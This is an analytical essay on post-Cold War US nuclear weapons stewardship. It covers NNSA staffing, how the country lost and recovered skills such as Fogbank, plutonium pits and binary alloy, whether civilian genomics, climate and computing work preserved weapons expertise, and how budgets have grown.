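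These federal employees are government overseers. They manage contracts, check safety and security, and supervise the companies and universities that run the sites, while the designers and almost all of the other weapons scientists work for the contractors. A 12 percent fall in NNSA's federal staff therefore does not mean that Los Alamos or Livermore has lost 12 percent of its scientists. The contractor workforce has in fact been growing:

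| Date | Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1992 | Contractor staff in the weapons program | about 52,000 |
| Fiscal 2003 | Contractor staff in the weapons program | about 26,000 |
| Fiscal 2019 | All NNSA contractor staff | 52,500 |
| Fiscal 2022 | All NNSA contractor staff | 59,400 |
| 2026 | All NNSA contractor staff | about 70,000 |
| Early fiscal 2025 | NNSA federal staff | 1,991 |
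| Second quarter, fiscal 2026 | NNSA federal staff | 1,755 |

The first two rows come from GAO's 2005 review and exclude contractors in NNSA's other programs, so they are not directly comparable with the later rows. The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from Exchange Monitor, and the latest from GAO's October report. There is now roughly one federal employee for every 40 contractor employees.

Some laboratory staff might welcome lighter supervision. In 1999 the Chiles Commission found too many federal officials with overlapping duties, many without the technical background for their jobs, and wanted a reorganization with fewer people at headquarters. But the recent losses, which included nuclear engineers and contract specialists, came mainly from people deciding to leave, so they probably did not remove the least useful jobs first. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil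 service reductions* (Newhouse 2026) reports that the agency has reduced its oversight of how sites protect nuclear material. If the remaining officials also take longer to approve contractors' requests, the laboratories could find it harder to hire.

The contractor total is a poor measure of design skill. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Weapons Production Careers* puts the laboratory's workforce at more than 15,000 and advertises early-career jobs making pits and detonators. Los Alamos could hire a thousand people for such jobs without gaining anyone able to judge a primary. NNSA began to study how many scientists and engineers it needs but never finished, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a July report on research facilities and staff.

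## Which skills were lost anyway, and what did recovery cost?

After 1992 the US government spent heavily on experiments and computers for weapon designers, but let several of the manufacturing skills behind the same weapons lapse. It later had to recover at least three of these skills: making a material code-named Fogbank, plutonium pits, and a metal called binary alloy.

The imbalance between the laboratories and the plants goes back to the first plans. The team that designed stockpile stewardship in 1993 included nobody from a plant, and the program's major new projects all went to the laboratories. Meanwhile the plants shrank, including Y-12 in Tennessee, which made both Fogbank and binary alloy.

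The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that weapons scientists were recording their know-how in secret vaults in New Mexico and California, in an effort called the Knowledge Preservation Project. Scientists at Los Alamos said that without this archive, in 10 or 20 years the country might be unable to maintain its stockpile or restart production. They were right to worry about production, but the archive recorded what leading laboratory scientists knew, and much of the skill that lapsed belonged to people in factories.

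### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead that the Navy carries on its submarines. NNSA will not say what it is or what it does. Y-12 made it in the 1980s. The production facilities shut in the 1990s, after the country stopped building new warheads, leaving only a pilot plant that could make small quantities.

In 2000 NNSA began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. According to GAO's 2009 report on the program, NNSA listed the material among its highest risks from the start. Y-12 had kept few records of how it made the material, and almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left.

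NNSA sensibly planned for Y-12 to build a new Fogbank plant early enough to give its staff two years to relearn the process before full production. The staff would practice in the pilot plant during construction, and NNSA would develop another material that was easier to make as a backup.

The new plant, the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 program could not settle the dispute because the position carried no authority over the construction. NNSA also stopped paying for the pilot plant in 2003 because other warheads had priority, and did not resume until 2004.

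NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank almost immediately. It was confident it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. The Navy also preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and Los Alamos's simulations were not yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave the same way.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue," which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and plants, but it still missed its September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead and finished that warhead a year later. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

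- $22 million to fix Fogbank production
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all
- $24 million to keep Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, ready while it waited

This was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected to spend on the W76 program, though it did not include the cost of the new Fogbank plant. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads.

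NNSA announced in February 2009 that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead into the stockpile. In June, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work* (2009), citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that the Navy had not yet received any. In August, NNSA published answers to questions about Fogbank, which the Center reprinted, and said that the material was not causing the delivery delay. NNSA had already announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

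GAO explained why Y-12 ran out of time. "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained," a 2009 article in Los Alamos's weapons journal, addressed the technical problem. The original makers had succeeded without knowing which feature of their process mattered, so the later generation that tried to repeat it had no reason to take special care over that feature.

Knowledge that workers don't know they have is harder to preserve than tacit knowledge. A skilled worker who cannot explain a technique can still teach it to an apprentice, but the original Fogbank makers did not know there was anything to teach. Interviews with all of them, or perfect records of what they believed they were doing, might still have missed it. While the old plant kept running the same way, its staff could make good Fogbank without understanding why it was good. Once Los Alamos and Y-12 had found out why, they presumably understood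 the material better than the people who first made it.

The Fogbank affair soon became part of the argument over the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Some people said the loss of materials and workers proved that the country could not keep refurbishing old warheads and needed new ones. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* replied that Los Alamos's article showed Fogbank production had only needed some emphasis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought that GAO had found poor planning and incompetent management, and that these did not cast doubt on stewardship itself.

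The dates partly support these critics. NNSA had known about the risk for seven years when the bad batches appeared, and it was making good Fogbank about a year after it made the work a priority. But the laboratories and plants needed that year of urgent work because the skill had been lost. Better management would have shortened the recovery, but NNSA would still have needed one.

Spending on design skill helped the laboratories get closer to replacing Fogbank, although they could not tell Y-12 how its former workers had made it. By 2007 the simulations had improved enough for Los Alamos to take a substitute seriously, and it planned to certify one by the end of 2009.

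### Plutonium pits

The loss of Fogbank was little known, but everyone in the weapons program knew that the country had stopped making plutonium pits. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made them from 1952 to 1989, including most of those still in the stockpile. In 1989 federal agents raided the plant to investigate environmental crimes, and the Energy Department stopped plutonium work there over safety problems. President Bush halted warhead production in 1992, which removed the plant's main purpose.

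Rocky Flats kept much better records than Y-12 had kept of Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault, filled with data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings. Even so, eighteen years passed before Los Alamos could announce, in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007), that it had made pits fit for the stockpile. It made about 30, for the Navy's W88 warhead, and then stopped for more than a decade.

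In October 2024, 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped making them, NNSA certified the first pit for the new W87-1 warhead. Los Alamos director Thom Mason has since said that the laboratory "exceeded all" its production objectives, according to Defense Daily's *Director Says LANL Exceeds Pit Production Objectives*, but he would not give an exact number, so outsiders cannot tell how many pits it has made. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. The Energy Department's goal is 100 pits during the Trump administration.

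The military requirement is much higher. NNSA must be able to make at least 80 pits a year, and Defense Daily's *NNSA No. 2 Committed To A "Two-Site Solution" For Pits* says the agency expects more than 50 of them to come from a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Congress wanted this capacity by 2030. SRS Watch (2026), a group that opposes the plant, cites a February report by Congress's auditors that gives 2035 as the start of operations.

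NNSA approved the cost and schedule for the plant's main building on October 15, 2026 and authorized full construction, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*. The approved cost is $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). It could easily rise, because NNSA's plan allowed it to set the figure with the design only 60 percent complete, though the Energy Department normally requires 90 percent.

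Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the full cost of restoring pit production. GAO found that, as of April 2026, NNSA had certified its first new pit but still had no full cost estimate that met GAO's standards. NNSA planned to finish one that December.

Part of the money is for relearning the work. In March 2026 NNSA approved full construction of a training center at Savannah River, where operators will practice on the same kinds of equipment as in the real plant but with substitutes for plutonium, according to Savannah River Nuclear Solutions' *NNSA announces approval to begin full construction of SRS specialized training facility* (2026). NNSA considers this practice necessary even though it has the written procedures from Rocky Flats.

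The ability to build such plants may have faded too. GAO blamed part of the Fogbank delay on Y-12's lack of recent experience in managing construction. In February 2026 GAO reported that eight of the 12 major NNSA projects still in planning were on hold or dealing with design changes and problems. Large public projects often run late even when their builders are experienced, so this evidence is only suggestive.

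### Binary alloy

On November 5, 2026, NNSA announced that Y-12 could again make binary alloy, which is used in the radiation cases that enclose essential components of a warhead (Department of Energy, *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years*, 2026). For two decades the weapons program had relied on a limited supply of old material. Experts from Livermore and Los Alamos checked the manufacturing process and the finished metal before NNSA gave its approval.

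The department did not say why production had stopped around 2006 or what the restart cost, and it presented the restart as an achievement of the Trump administration. Y-12 may have lost the skill, or it may have stopped on purpose because it had enough metal in storage. Either way, NNSA could use the stored metal to keep working on warheads while Y-12 prepared to restart. When NNSA had trouble with Fogbank, it had no such reserve to keep the W76 on schedule.

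| | Fogbank | Pits | Binary alloy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production stopped | 1990s | 1989 | About 2006 |
| Why | No new warheads | Safety and environmental problems, then no new warheads | Not public |
| Who noticed | NNSA, in 2000 | Everyone, at once | Not public |
| Production resumed | Spring 2008 | 2007 in small numbers; large plant expected in 2035 | November 2026 |
| Known cost | $69 million, plus a new plant | $23.5 billion for one building | Not public |

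### Why the skills disappeared

In the two cases with a public explanation, the weapons program stopped needing the product. Workers with nothing to make retire or find other jobs, and the plant has no reason to train successors. When few people have a skill, it can be lost in a single round of early retirement. The weapons plants used early retirement to cut staff during the 1990s. Britain had similar trouble with submarines after a long gap between designs.

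NNSA could keep skills from being lost when it chose to pay for them. Part of the $24 million it spent on Pantex during the Fogbank delay maintained the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads. Pantex had no refurbished W76s to assemble at the time, but everyone expected the work to start, so the money was easy to justify. Paying to preserve Fogbank skills at Y-12 would have been harder to justify in 1995, because nobody could have said when the plant would need the material.

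Poor records only partly explain slow recovery. Y-12 had few records for Fogbank and Rocky Flats had hundreds of boxes of them for pits, yet pits took longer to recover. The comparison is imperfect because plutonium is far more dangerous to work with and Fogbank never needed a plant on the scale of Savannah River's. Good records can shorten the relearning, but a site still needs the building, equipment and trained crew.

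Overconfidence slowed the recoveries. The first warhead that NNSA refurbished, the W87, cost over $300 million more than planned and ran about two years late, partly because the agency was restarting idle production lines. In its own review of the program, NNSA warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. It had relied on this assumption in 2000, when it gave up on a substitute for Fogbank.

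A restart rarely repeats the old work exactly, even when the country has done that work before. Y-12 had to make Fogbank in a new building with new staff, and partway through the project NNSA told the contractor to apply stricter nuclear safety rules. Any of these changes can affect a process that nobody fully understands, so preserving the original recipe would have solved only part of the problem.

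### Was the loss a mistake?

Maintaining every skill would have been wasteful. Three years of standby at Pantex would have cost more than the $69 million NNSA spent on the Fogbank delay. The Fogbank line was surely much smaller than Pantex and would have cost less to keep open, but the country needed no Fogbank for more than a decade. Considering only money, closing the line was probably reasonable.

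Closing the production plant without properly recording the process was not justified, since records cost little while the people who know the work are still employed. Y-12 kept the pilot plant anyway, and making a few batches a year there would have let a small team pass on the work and perhaps discover what the original makers had missed. These cheap measures would not have removed the risk, but they could have given NNSA a much better start in 2000.

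Sometimes NNSA managed without recovering the skill. The B61 bomb needed a plastic that no one made anymore, and NNSA spent $11 million on a replacement that did not work. It then learned that the military no longer needed the bomb to work in some of the conditions that had made the old plastic unsuitable. It could salvage the original plastic from bombs it was taking apart, and it had only about a third as many bombs to refurbish as planned. This took a good deal of luck, but the weapons program could have asked the military about its requirements before paying for the replacement.

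The same question about pits involves far more money. If Savannah River begins work in 2035, 46 years after Rocky Flats stopped, $23.5 billion spread over those years is about $510 million a year. Keeping Rocky Flats open would have saved money only if running, repairing and eventually replacing it had cost less than that. This estimate is crude because it ignores inflation and NNSA's other spending on pits. It also treats the closure as a financial choice, although the government stopped work because the plant was unsafe.

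Some critics think the country still doesn't need the new plant. Common Dreams' *Don't Pull the Trigger* (2026), an opinion piece, says that more than 15,000 pits are in storage at Pantex, over 5,000 of them suitable as a strategic reserve, and that aging studies found pits should last many decades. It also says that NNSA has refused to release a newer study by the JASON scientists, finished in 2025. Its suggestion that the results are inconvenient is only a guess. But if the existing pits are good enough, most of the $23.5 billion cost comes from wanting new warheads, and closing Rocky Flats has saved money for 37 years.

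In 1989, though, no one knew how long pits would last, and the reassuring results came only in 2006. It was fortunate that the pits aged well, because a replacement factory could not have been built quickly at any price. Even now, the Savannah River plant is about nine years from making its first pit.

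## Did genomics, climate science and computing keep weapons expertise alive?

When the government stopped ordering warheads, the workers who made Fogbank at Y-12 had nothing else to make. Los Alamos and Livermore had other work, including research on DNA, the climate and computing. That difference does not by itself show that the research kept their weapons experts employed and alert until the country needed them again.

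The timing makes that doubtful. The laboratories started most of their work in genomics, climate science and computing before the last nuclear test in 1992, some of it in the 1950s, so they cannot have invented it to fill the gap left by the end of testing. "Keeping expertise alive" can also mean several things. Civilian science might have helped the laboratories survive as institutions, attract able young scientists, or preserve the judgment of the people who decide whether an old warhead still works. A laboratory could stay open and hire able scientists and still lose that judgment.

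### From bomb survivors to the genome

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program before the Department of Energy existed, funded genetics research because it needed to know what radiation does to people. The department's *History of the DOE Human Genome Program* (1992) records that the commission and its successors had long sponsored research on how DNA is copied, damaged and repaired, and on what mutations do.

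One of the hardest problems was detecting mutations in the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Geneticists expected the radiation to have caused extra mutations, but existing methods had found no increase among more than 12,000 of the children. In December 1984 the department sponsored a meeting at Alta, Utah, to ask whether new ways of analyzing DNA could detect one.

The participants decided that they could not measure the expected increase of about 30 percent with any feasible effort. Scientists would have had to examine some 45 billion base pairs, the units of DNA, from the children alone, or about 15 complete human genomes. In 1986 scientists were adding about two million base pairs a year to the known total, so at that pace the job would have taken more than 20,000 years.

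Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* recounts what happened next, drawing on interviews and internal memos. In October 1985 Charles DeLisi, the new head of the department's health and environmental research office, got the idea of a dedicated project to sequence human DNA from a draft report on detecting mutations, which discussed the Alta meeting. He and a colleague, David Smith, asked the biologists at Los Alamos for comments, and they sent five enthusiastic pages just before Christmas. Smith warned that critics would call the work drudgery. DeLisi replied that the question was "whether the grinding should be spread out over 30 years or compressed into 10."

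The Department of Energy explains its 1980s proposal to sequence the human genome as part of its long-standing mission to understand the health risks of producing and using energy. Cook-Deegan's memos show another motive. DeLisi and his superior wanted the department to have the same standing in biology that it had in high-energy physics, and DeLisi and Smith set out to create a new mission for its laboratories. Some biologists found the official reason unconvincing because they thought sequencing the whole genome to look for mutations was like buying a sledgehammer to put in thumbtacks.

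Many molecular biologists opposed the plan because they feared it would take money from their own research. At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1986, David Botstein warned that researchers could become "indentured" to mindless sequencing, and the audience applauded. DeLisi still went ahead, moving $4.5 million from other work in fiscal 1987. The department sought $12 million for 1988, $18 million for 1989 and $28 million for 1990. An advisory panel thought the program should get $200 million a year.

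The weapons laboratories' future did figure in the argument for the genome project, but that was five years before testing ended. In May 1987 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos and Sandia, gathered laboratory directors and other advisers in the Capitol and asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" He wanted the laboratories to have work that did not depend on the Cold War. Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), suggested studying the human genome. Another participant helped Domenici's staff draft a bill that gave the Energy Department the job.

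So genome research was partly an attempt to protect the laboratories, and Domenici saw the danger to them earlier than most people. But the laboratories' weapons work made it harder to attract biologists. Most people expected Livermore to become one of the program's centers, but in 1987 the department chose Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory whose proposal the department's staff had initially rejected. Livermore waited several years for the same status. Cook-Deegan explains that the weapons laboratories answered to a different part of the department, that their contracts complicated patents and exchanges of staff, and that new researchers would prefer Berkeley to an "isolated steppe known best for the birth of the fusion bomb."

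Los Alamos had an older and stronger claim to a role in genetics. In 1979 Walter Goad, a physicist there, started a computer library of DNA sequences, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls a pioneering effort. In 1982, with funding from NIH and other agencies, it became GenBank, the national database. For the first few years, staff typed in sequences from published articles. According to *GenBank Transition Provides Continuity* (Human Genome News, 1992), the database grew from 1.5 million nucleotides in 1985 to more than 100 million in 1992.

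GenBank did not support Los Alamos for long after the Cold War, because NIH moved the database to its own biotechnology center on October 1, 1992, about a week after the last US nuclear test. The Department of Energy kept a role in genetics, and in 1997 it combined the genome centers at Livermore, Los Alamos and Berkeley into the Joint Genome Institute.

### Fallout, weather and climate

Scientists who tested bombs in the open air had to know where the wind would carry the fallout, so they began studying the atmosphere early. *Nuclear weapons' surprising contribution to climate science* (2012) summarizes the work of Paul Edwards, a historian at the University of Michigan, who found that nuclear weapons research and climate science have long been closely linked.

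Nuclear tests left radioactive carbon in the air, and scientists followed it into the oceans and living things, which helped them work out how carbon dioxide from burning fuel would move. Scientists later tracked radiation from the Fukushima reactor accident with networks and models descended from those used to track fallout. Climate models also helped show what a nuclear war would do to the planet, which nobody could have learned from tests.

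The closest connection was in the mathematics. A weapons designer calculating a shock wave and a meteorologist calculating a storm both solve equations for a moving fluid. The computer divides space into small cells, works out how much mass, momentum and energy flows into each cell from its neighbors during a short interval, updates the cells, and repeats the process for the next interval.

Halving the width of the grid cells in each direction produces eight times as many cells. The time interval must also be about half as long, or a disturbance could cross a whole cell within one interval. The computer therefore has to do about 16 times as much work, which is why both groups have always wanted the biggest machines available.

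People also moved between the fields. Around 1960 Cecil Leith, a Livermore physicist who had worked on weapons calculations, built one of the first computer models of the global atmosphere. Later in the decade he left for a civilian research center.

Livermore's best-known contribution to climate science, the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison, began in 1989. Its staff help research groups around the world run their climate models on the same problems, collect the results in a common format, and compare them with one another and with observations. Weapons scientists also have to choose between models that fit the same data. Climate scientists can compare dozens of models from many countries, but only two American laboratories model complete nuclear weapons.

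In 2018 the Energy Department released its own model, the Energy Exascale Earth System Model, which simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on the department's largest computers. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work on it with colleagues from civilian laboratories.

Someone who spends ten years on a global climate model learns a good deal that would be useful in weapons work. Clouds are usually too small for the model's cells, so programmers represent them with approximations and adjustable numbers. They learn that a model can match past data because someone tuned it to, and that such a match is a poor reason to trust its predictions. Weapons designers had the same problem with their own adjustable numbers, which they called "knobs."

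Climate modelers don't have to calculate nuclear chain reactions or how plutonium behaves under explosive shock. New measurements of the atmosphere can also soon show that they were wrong about a weather pattern, while weapons designers have had no nuclear tests to check their predictions against since 1992.

### Who else used the computers

Civilian scientists were using the weapons laboratories' computers and programs long before testing ended. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission set up a computer center at Livermore for researchers around the country working on fusion power. The center later served other energy research. In 1996 the Energy Department moved it to Berkeley, so Livermore lost another important piece of civilian science a few years after the Cold War.

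Industry benefited too. In 1976 John Hallquist, a Livermore engineer, wrote a program called DYNA3D to calculate what happens to a bomb when it hits the ground. Carmakers began using it to simulate crashes, since car frames and bomb cases crumple according to the same mechanics. In the late 1980s Hallquist left Livermore to start a company that developed the program commercially.

In these cases weapons work helped civilian science. Civilian science surely helped weapons work too, but it is harder to show how much. Outside users find errors in a program that its developers have missed, and a method that works on many problems deserves more trust than one tried on only one. But the money mostly went from weapons work to civilian science. The 1995 Galvin report, by a government task force, noted that defense funds had traditionally paid for much of the basic science at the weapons laboratories.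 After 1992 the weapons program also paid for the large parallel machines of its own computing initiative, ASCI.

### The search for new missions

Agreements with private companies were the laboratories' most visible new activity after the Cold War. Congress had authorized them slightly earlier, in 1989, when it allowed contractor-run laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). A laboratory and a company could share staff, equipment and inventions on a joint project, and the company often got federal money toward the cost.

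The laboratories signed these agreements quickly. The Scientist's *In Hot Pursuit Of Post-Cold War Survival, Weapons Labs Seek Industrial Partnerships* reported that the three weapons laboratories had more than 100 in about 1993, with carmakers, aerospace firms, textile companies and others. The Clinton administration encouraged the agreements because it saw the laboratories as a bridge between basic research and industry. The three laboratories then had combined budgets of about $3.4 billion and more than 24,000 employees.

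Reviewers soon objected. In January 1995 GAO's *Department of Energy* (1995) reported that the national laboratories lacked clear missions and were not working together well on national problems. A month later the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board released *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), usually called the Galvin report after Robert Galvin of Motorola, who chaired the task force. The task force had spent ten months studying ten laboratories, including the three weapons laboratories.

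They found it "ironic" that the laboratories were "searching so hard" for new missions when their old ones still included plenty of important work. They thought the laboratories had more money than their traditional work required and could not expect to stay the same size by claiming new missions. They did not object to genetics or climate research, and listed both among the laboratories' achievements.

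The task force's harshest criticism was of the idea that the laboratories could supply useful technology to a broad range of industries, which it called "a myth." It thought the laboratories were most likely to help companies through long-term research in national security, energy and the environment, and least likely to help with short-term product development in other fields. Some firms mainly wanted the federal money, and some agreements covered work that the laboratories would have done anyway.

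The task force also noted that the laboratories measured success partly by counting new agreements. None seemed to measure how well they brought in technology from companies or universities for their own missions. Without such a measure, nobody could tell whether a partnership with a carmaker had helped weapons work.

The agreements declined almost as fast as they had grown. According to *Senate Report 107-30*, the number of new agreements fell by half between 1995 and 1998, and the department's defense programs sharply cut their funding. In July 2001, GAO's *Technology Transfer* reported that NNSA's laboratories and plants had turned to agreements that private partners paid for in full. SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes regional innovation, summarized the report as showing that the use of cooperative agreements had fallen by more than 90 percent. GAO then found a decline across the 12 laboratories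 that had worked most actively with industry.

The weapons sites' overall hiring recovered in the years after these partnerships declined, which suggests that the partnerships were not essential for keeping weapons staff. It is less clear whether design skill also recovered. By then, stewardship had become a secure source of work, which probably mattered more than the partnerships did.

The laboratories also supported new ideas less visibly, through what is now called laboratory-directed research and development. Scientists propose projects, and the director funds the best with a small share of the laboratory's budget, a share capped by Congress. The Galvin task force approved of this freedom because it helped keep the laboratories "lively and exciting places to work." But it thought that if a project outgrew the director's discretionary money and had little to do with the department's missions,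 the laboratory should find another sponsor or hand the work to private industry.

### Did this work keep the laboratories open?

The genome budgets were too small to have made much difference. The $28 million that the department sought for genome research in fiscal 1990 would have covered less than 1 percent of the weapons laboratories' combined budgets three years later, even if they had not had to share it with Berkeley and others. The $200 million a year that DeLisi's advisers wanted would have covered only about 6 percent.

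Outside customers help pay for a laboratory's buildings and shared services, and their contributions can add up even when each program is small. The Galvin task force accepted non-nuclear research at the weapons laboratories as long as a customer wanted it and paid a fair share of the overhead. Civilian work was a useful supplement, but customers can leave, as NIH did with GenBank.

Livermore, which supported only four of the eleven weapon designs in the stockpile, was the laboratory most in danger. The Galvin task force recommended moving its direct work on the stockpile to the other laboratories over about five years, as conditions allowed. Livermore would keep enough design skill to help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, check the other laboratories' work for several years, and do experiments on the National Ignition Facility if the government built it there. The Los Angeles Times article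 *It's Not Just a Question of Welfare for Scientists* called the laboratories' future "very uncertain."

Under this plan, Livermore could have remained a large and respected research laboratory while losing most of its responsibility for nuclear weapons. More success in genomics or climate science would have made that outcome easier to accept, so people who wanted to preserve weapons expertise had some reason to worry about such success.

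Later in 1995 President Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories. He said the country needed them to maintain confidence in its weapons under a test ban, so the weapons mission saved them. Civilian science may have helped by winning them more supporters in Congress, though their most important supporter, Domenici, already had reason to back them because two were in his state.

### Did it bring in good recruits?

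The case that basic research helped recruitment is stronger, but it rests mostly on testimony. Most of the laboratory directors told the Galvin task force that they needed basic research to attract the most talented people, and the task force agreed. Ten years later, recruiters told GAO much the same. These witnesses had an interest in the answer, since directors want research funding. Still, it is plausible that a young physicist would rather join a laboratory that publishes important work than one that only inspects old weapons.

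Basic research was a small part of most of the laboratories' work. It took about 19 percent of the research and development budgets of the ten laboratories in the Galvin study, and only 7 percent at Sandia. If recruits came for the basic research, they were attracted by a fairly small part of the institution, or perhaps by its reputation.

Genomics brought the laboratories prestige but few people trained for weapons work. A molecular biologist who comes to Los Alamos to map chromosomes is unlikely to end up assessing the primary of a warhead. Someone who writes fluid-flow programs for climate models, or a specialist in parallel computing, could make the change much more easily. The most valuable civilian programs for weapons work were probably those that needed large simulations, whatever their subject.

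Civilian work can also occupy new employees while they wait for security clearances, and it lets the laboratory judge their ability. Civilian work that used the same methods as the classified work would prepare them better than the unrelated tasks the Chiles Commission described.

Some of the interns and fellows whom Sandia and Livermore recruited stayed, but GAO's totals do not show how many went into weapons work, or how many of those became designers. To find out, a laboratory would have to track everyone it hired for civilian or director-funded research in a given year and see what they were doing ten years later. Budget figures are not enough, because a laboratory can spend a great deal on climate science without moving anyone into weapons design.

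Some expertise also left the weapons program. Leith went to study the atmosphere, and Hallquist took his computer program into private business. An exciting project outside weapons can attract a good recruit to the laboratory and then keep them from ever working on weapons. This is a loss only if the recruit would otherwise have joined the weapons program, and many probably would not have come to the laboratory at all.

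### Did it preserve weapons judgment?

The evidence that genomics, climate science and computing kept expertise alive is weakest for weapons judgment itself. Sequencing a chromosome doesn't teach anyone to predict a weapon's behavior, and climate modeling teaches only a related skill, making predictions with imperfect computer programs.

In the 1990s, civilian work was plainly not enough to keep weapons expertise alive. The laboratories had genome projects, climate programs and more than a hundred industry agreements, yet their weapons staff was shrinking and aging, which alarmed the Chiles Commission. This is a rough test, since the decline might have been even worse without the civilian work. The commission's remedies concerned the weapons program itself.

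The Galvin task force reached a similar view. It made attracting and keeping skilled people stewardship's first priority, and wanted managers to identify the critical skills they needed and hire for them. It did not suggest that general scientific excellence alone would produce those skills. It supported the National Ignition Facility, but warned that even this laser, which has a direct connection to weapons physics, might not attract the scientists and engineers that stewardship needed.

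Civilian science could still help weapons judgment indirectly. Galvin's group wanted outside scientists to have as much access to the new stewardship facilities as security allowed, and outsiders who use the same equipment can catch mistakes that insiders share. A weapons scientist who spends part of the year on a climate model may return with better methods and more doubts about the old ones. But this works only if the same person does both jobs. If climate scientists and weapons designers work separately and nobody is replacing the designers, the laboratory is losing its weapons judgment, however good its climate scientists are.

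### The Genesis Mission

The laboratories' newest venture outside weapons is in AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads, to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The department is connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and experimental facilities with AI systems, many of them from private companies. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists national security among the mission's aims, along with energy and scientific discovery.

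The Genesis Mission is far bigger than DeLisi's genome program. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the first year produced 297 projects at 369 institutions, and partners committed AI tools and computing worth $2.5 billion. A $293 million call for proposals in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Few molecular biologists were as keen on the genome project in 1986. Scientists are presumably less hostile to a new program when it offers money to so many of them.

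The Department of Energy made the last awards of the Genesis Mission's first year on October 8, 2026, giving 12 larger projects a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) names MIT, Harvard, Fermilab and a private fusion company among the project leaders. Because the money is spread so widely, Genesis is unlikely to become a main source of support for the weapons laboratories.

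It could change how scientists at the laboratories work, though. Oak Ridge, a civilian laboratory, leads nine Genesis projects and contributes to 32 more, MeriTalk reports. Its researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve system to the Frontier supercomputer, where it generates new versions of scientific programs for them to test. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said work that could take months or years now took days. But experts still have to check the results, and he said "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it."

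This problem would be worse at weapons laboratories. Oak Ridge's staff can check a new version of a program by comparing its answers with known ones or with an experiment. A weapons designer could test only parts of a new idea from an AI system and would have to judge the rest. Such tools would make experienced designers more valuable without training new ones.

The new program also includes biology. In October 2026 the department, NIH and Biohub, a philanthropic research organization, agreed to build open data for computer models that predict how living cells respond to interventions. ExecutiveGov reports that the department is investing more than $500 million over five years in the underlying cell research, and Biohub another $500 million. The department's share averages over $100 million a year, more than three times what it requested for genome research in fiscal 1990, without adjusting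 for inflation.

The Joint Genome Institute is one of the facilities that will do the work. The department's path to it began 42 years earlier at the Alta meeting, where scientists discussed how nuclear weapons had affected people's children. The institute's scientists will measure cells for AI models, and there is no reason to expect any of them to learn how a warhead ages.

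## Was so large a program necessary?

Civilian science probably helped the weapons laboratories recruit, but the weapons budget paid for most of the expertise that survived. That budget has grown far beyond what planners expected in 1993. Some critics thought from the beginning that the country could maintain its warheads for much less. Others thought no amount of money would be enough without nuclear tests.

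### What stewardship has cost

The team that designed stockpile stewardship estimated that it would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. The testing program had cost about the same, so the government would save nothing by ending it. There would be "no so-called peace dividend," as Reis and colleagues put it. The estimate held up at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000) still put the cost at $4.5 billion a year, but the budget later grew to several times that:

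| Fiscal year | Weapons budget |
|---|---|
| 1993 estimate | $4–5 billion a year |
| 2000 | about $4.5 billion |
| 2022 | $15.9 billion |
| 2023 | $17.1 billion |
| 2024 | $19.1 billion |
| 2025 | $19.3 billion |
| 2026 | $20.4 billion, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law |
| 2027 (requested) | $27.4 billion |

The figures for 2022 through 2024 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities*, and the later ones from the Department of Energy. All of them cover NNSA's whole weapons account, including factories, guards and transport. NNSA expected to commit most of the extra $3.9 billion in 2026, so some reports give about $24 billion for that year.

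Prices have a little more than doubled since 1993, so the planners' estimate equals roughly $9 billion to $11 billion a year in today's dollars. Congress provided about $92 billion over the five years from 2022 through 2026, not counting the separate law. After inflation, that is about as much as the planners expected to spend in their first decade.

Little of the recent growth in the weapons budget went to science. Between 2022 and 2026 the annual budget rose by $4.5 billion. Funding for weapons research, simulation and experiments rose by about $0.5 billion, to $3.3 billion, while funding for modernizing factories rose by $2.4 billion. Stewardship's first critics objected to the research, which now takes about a sixth of the budget.

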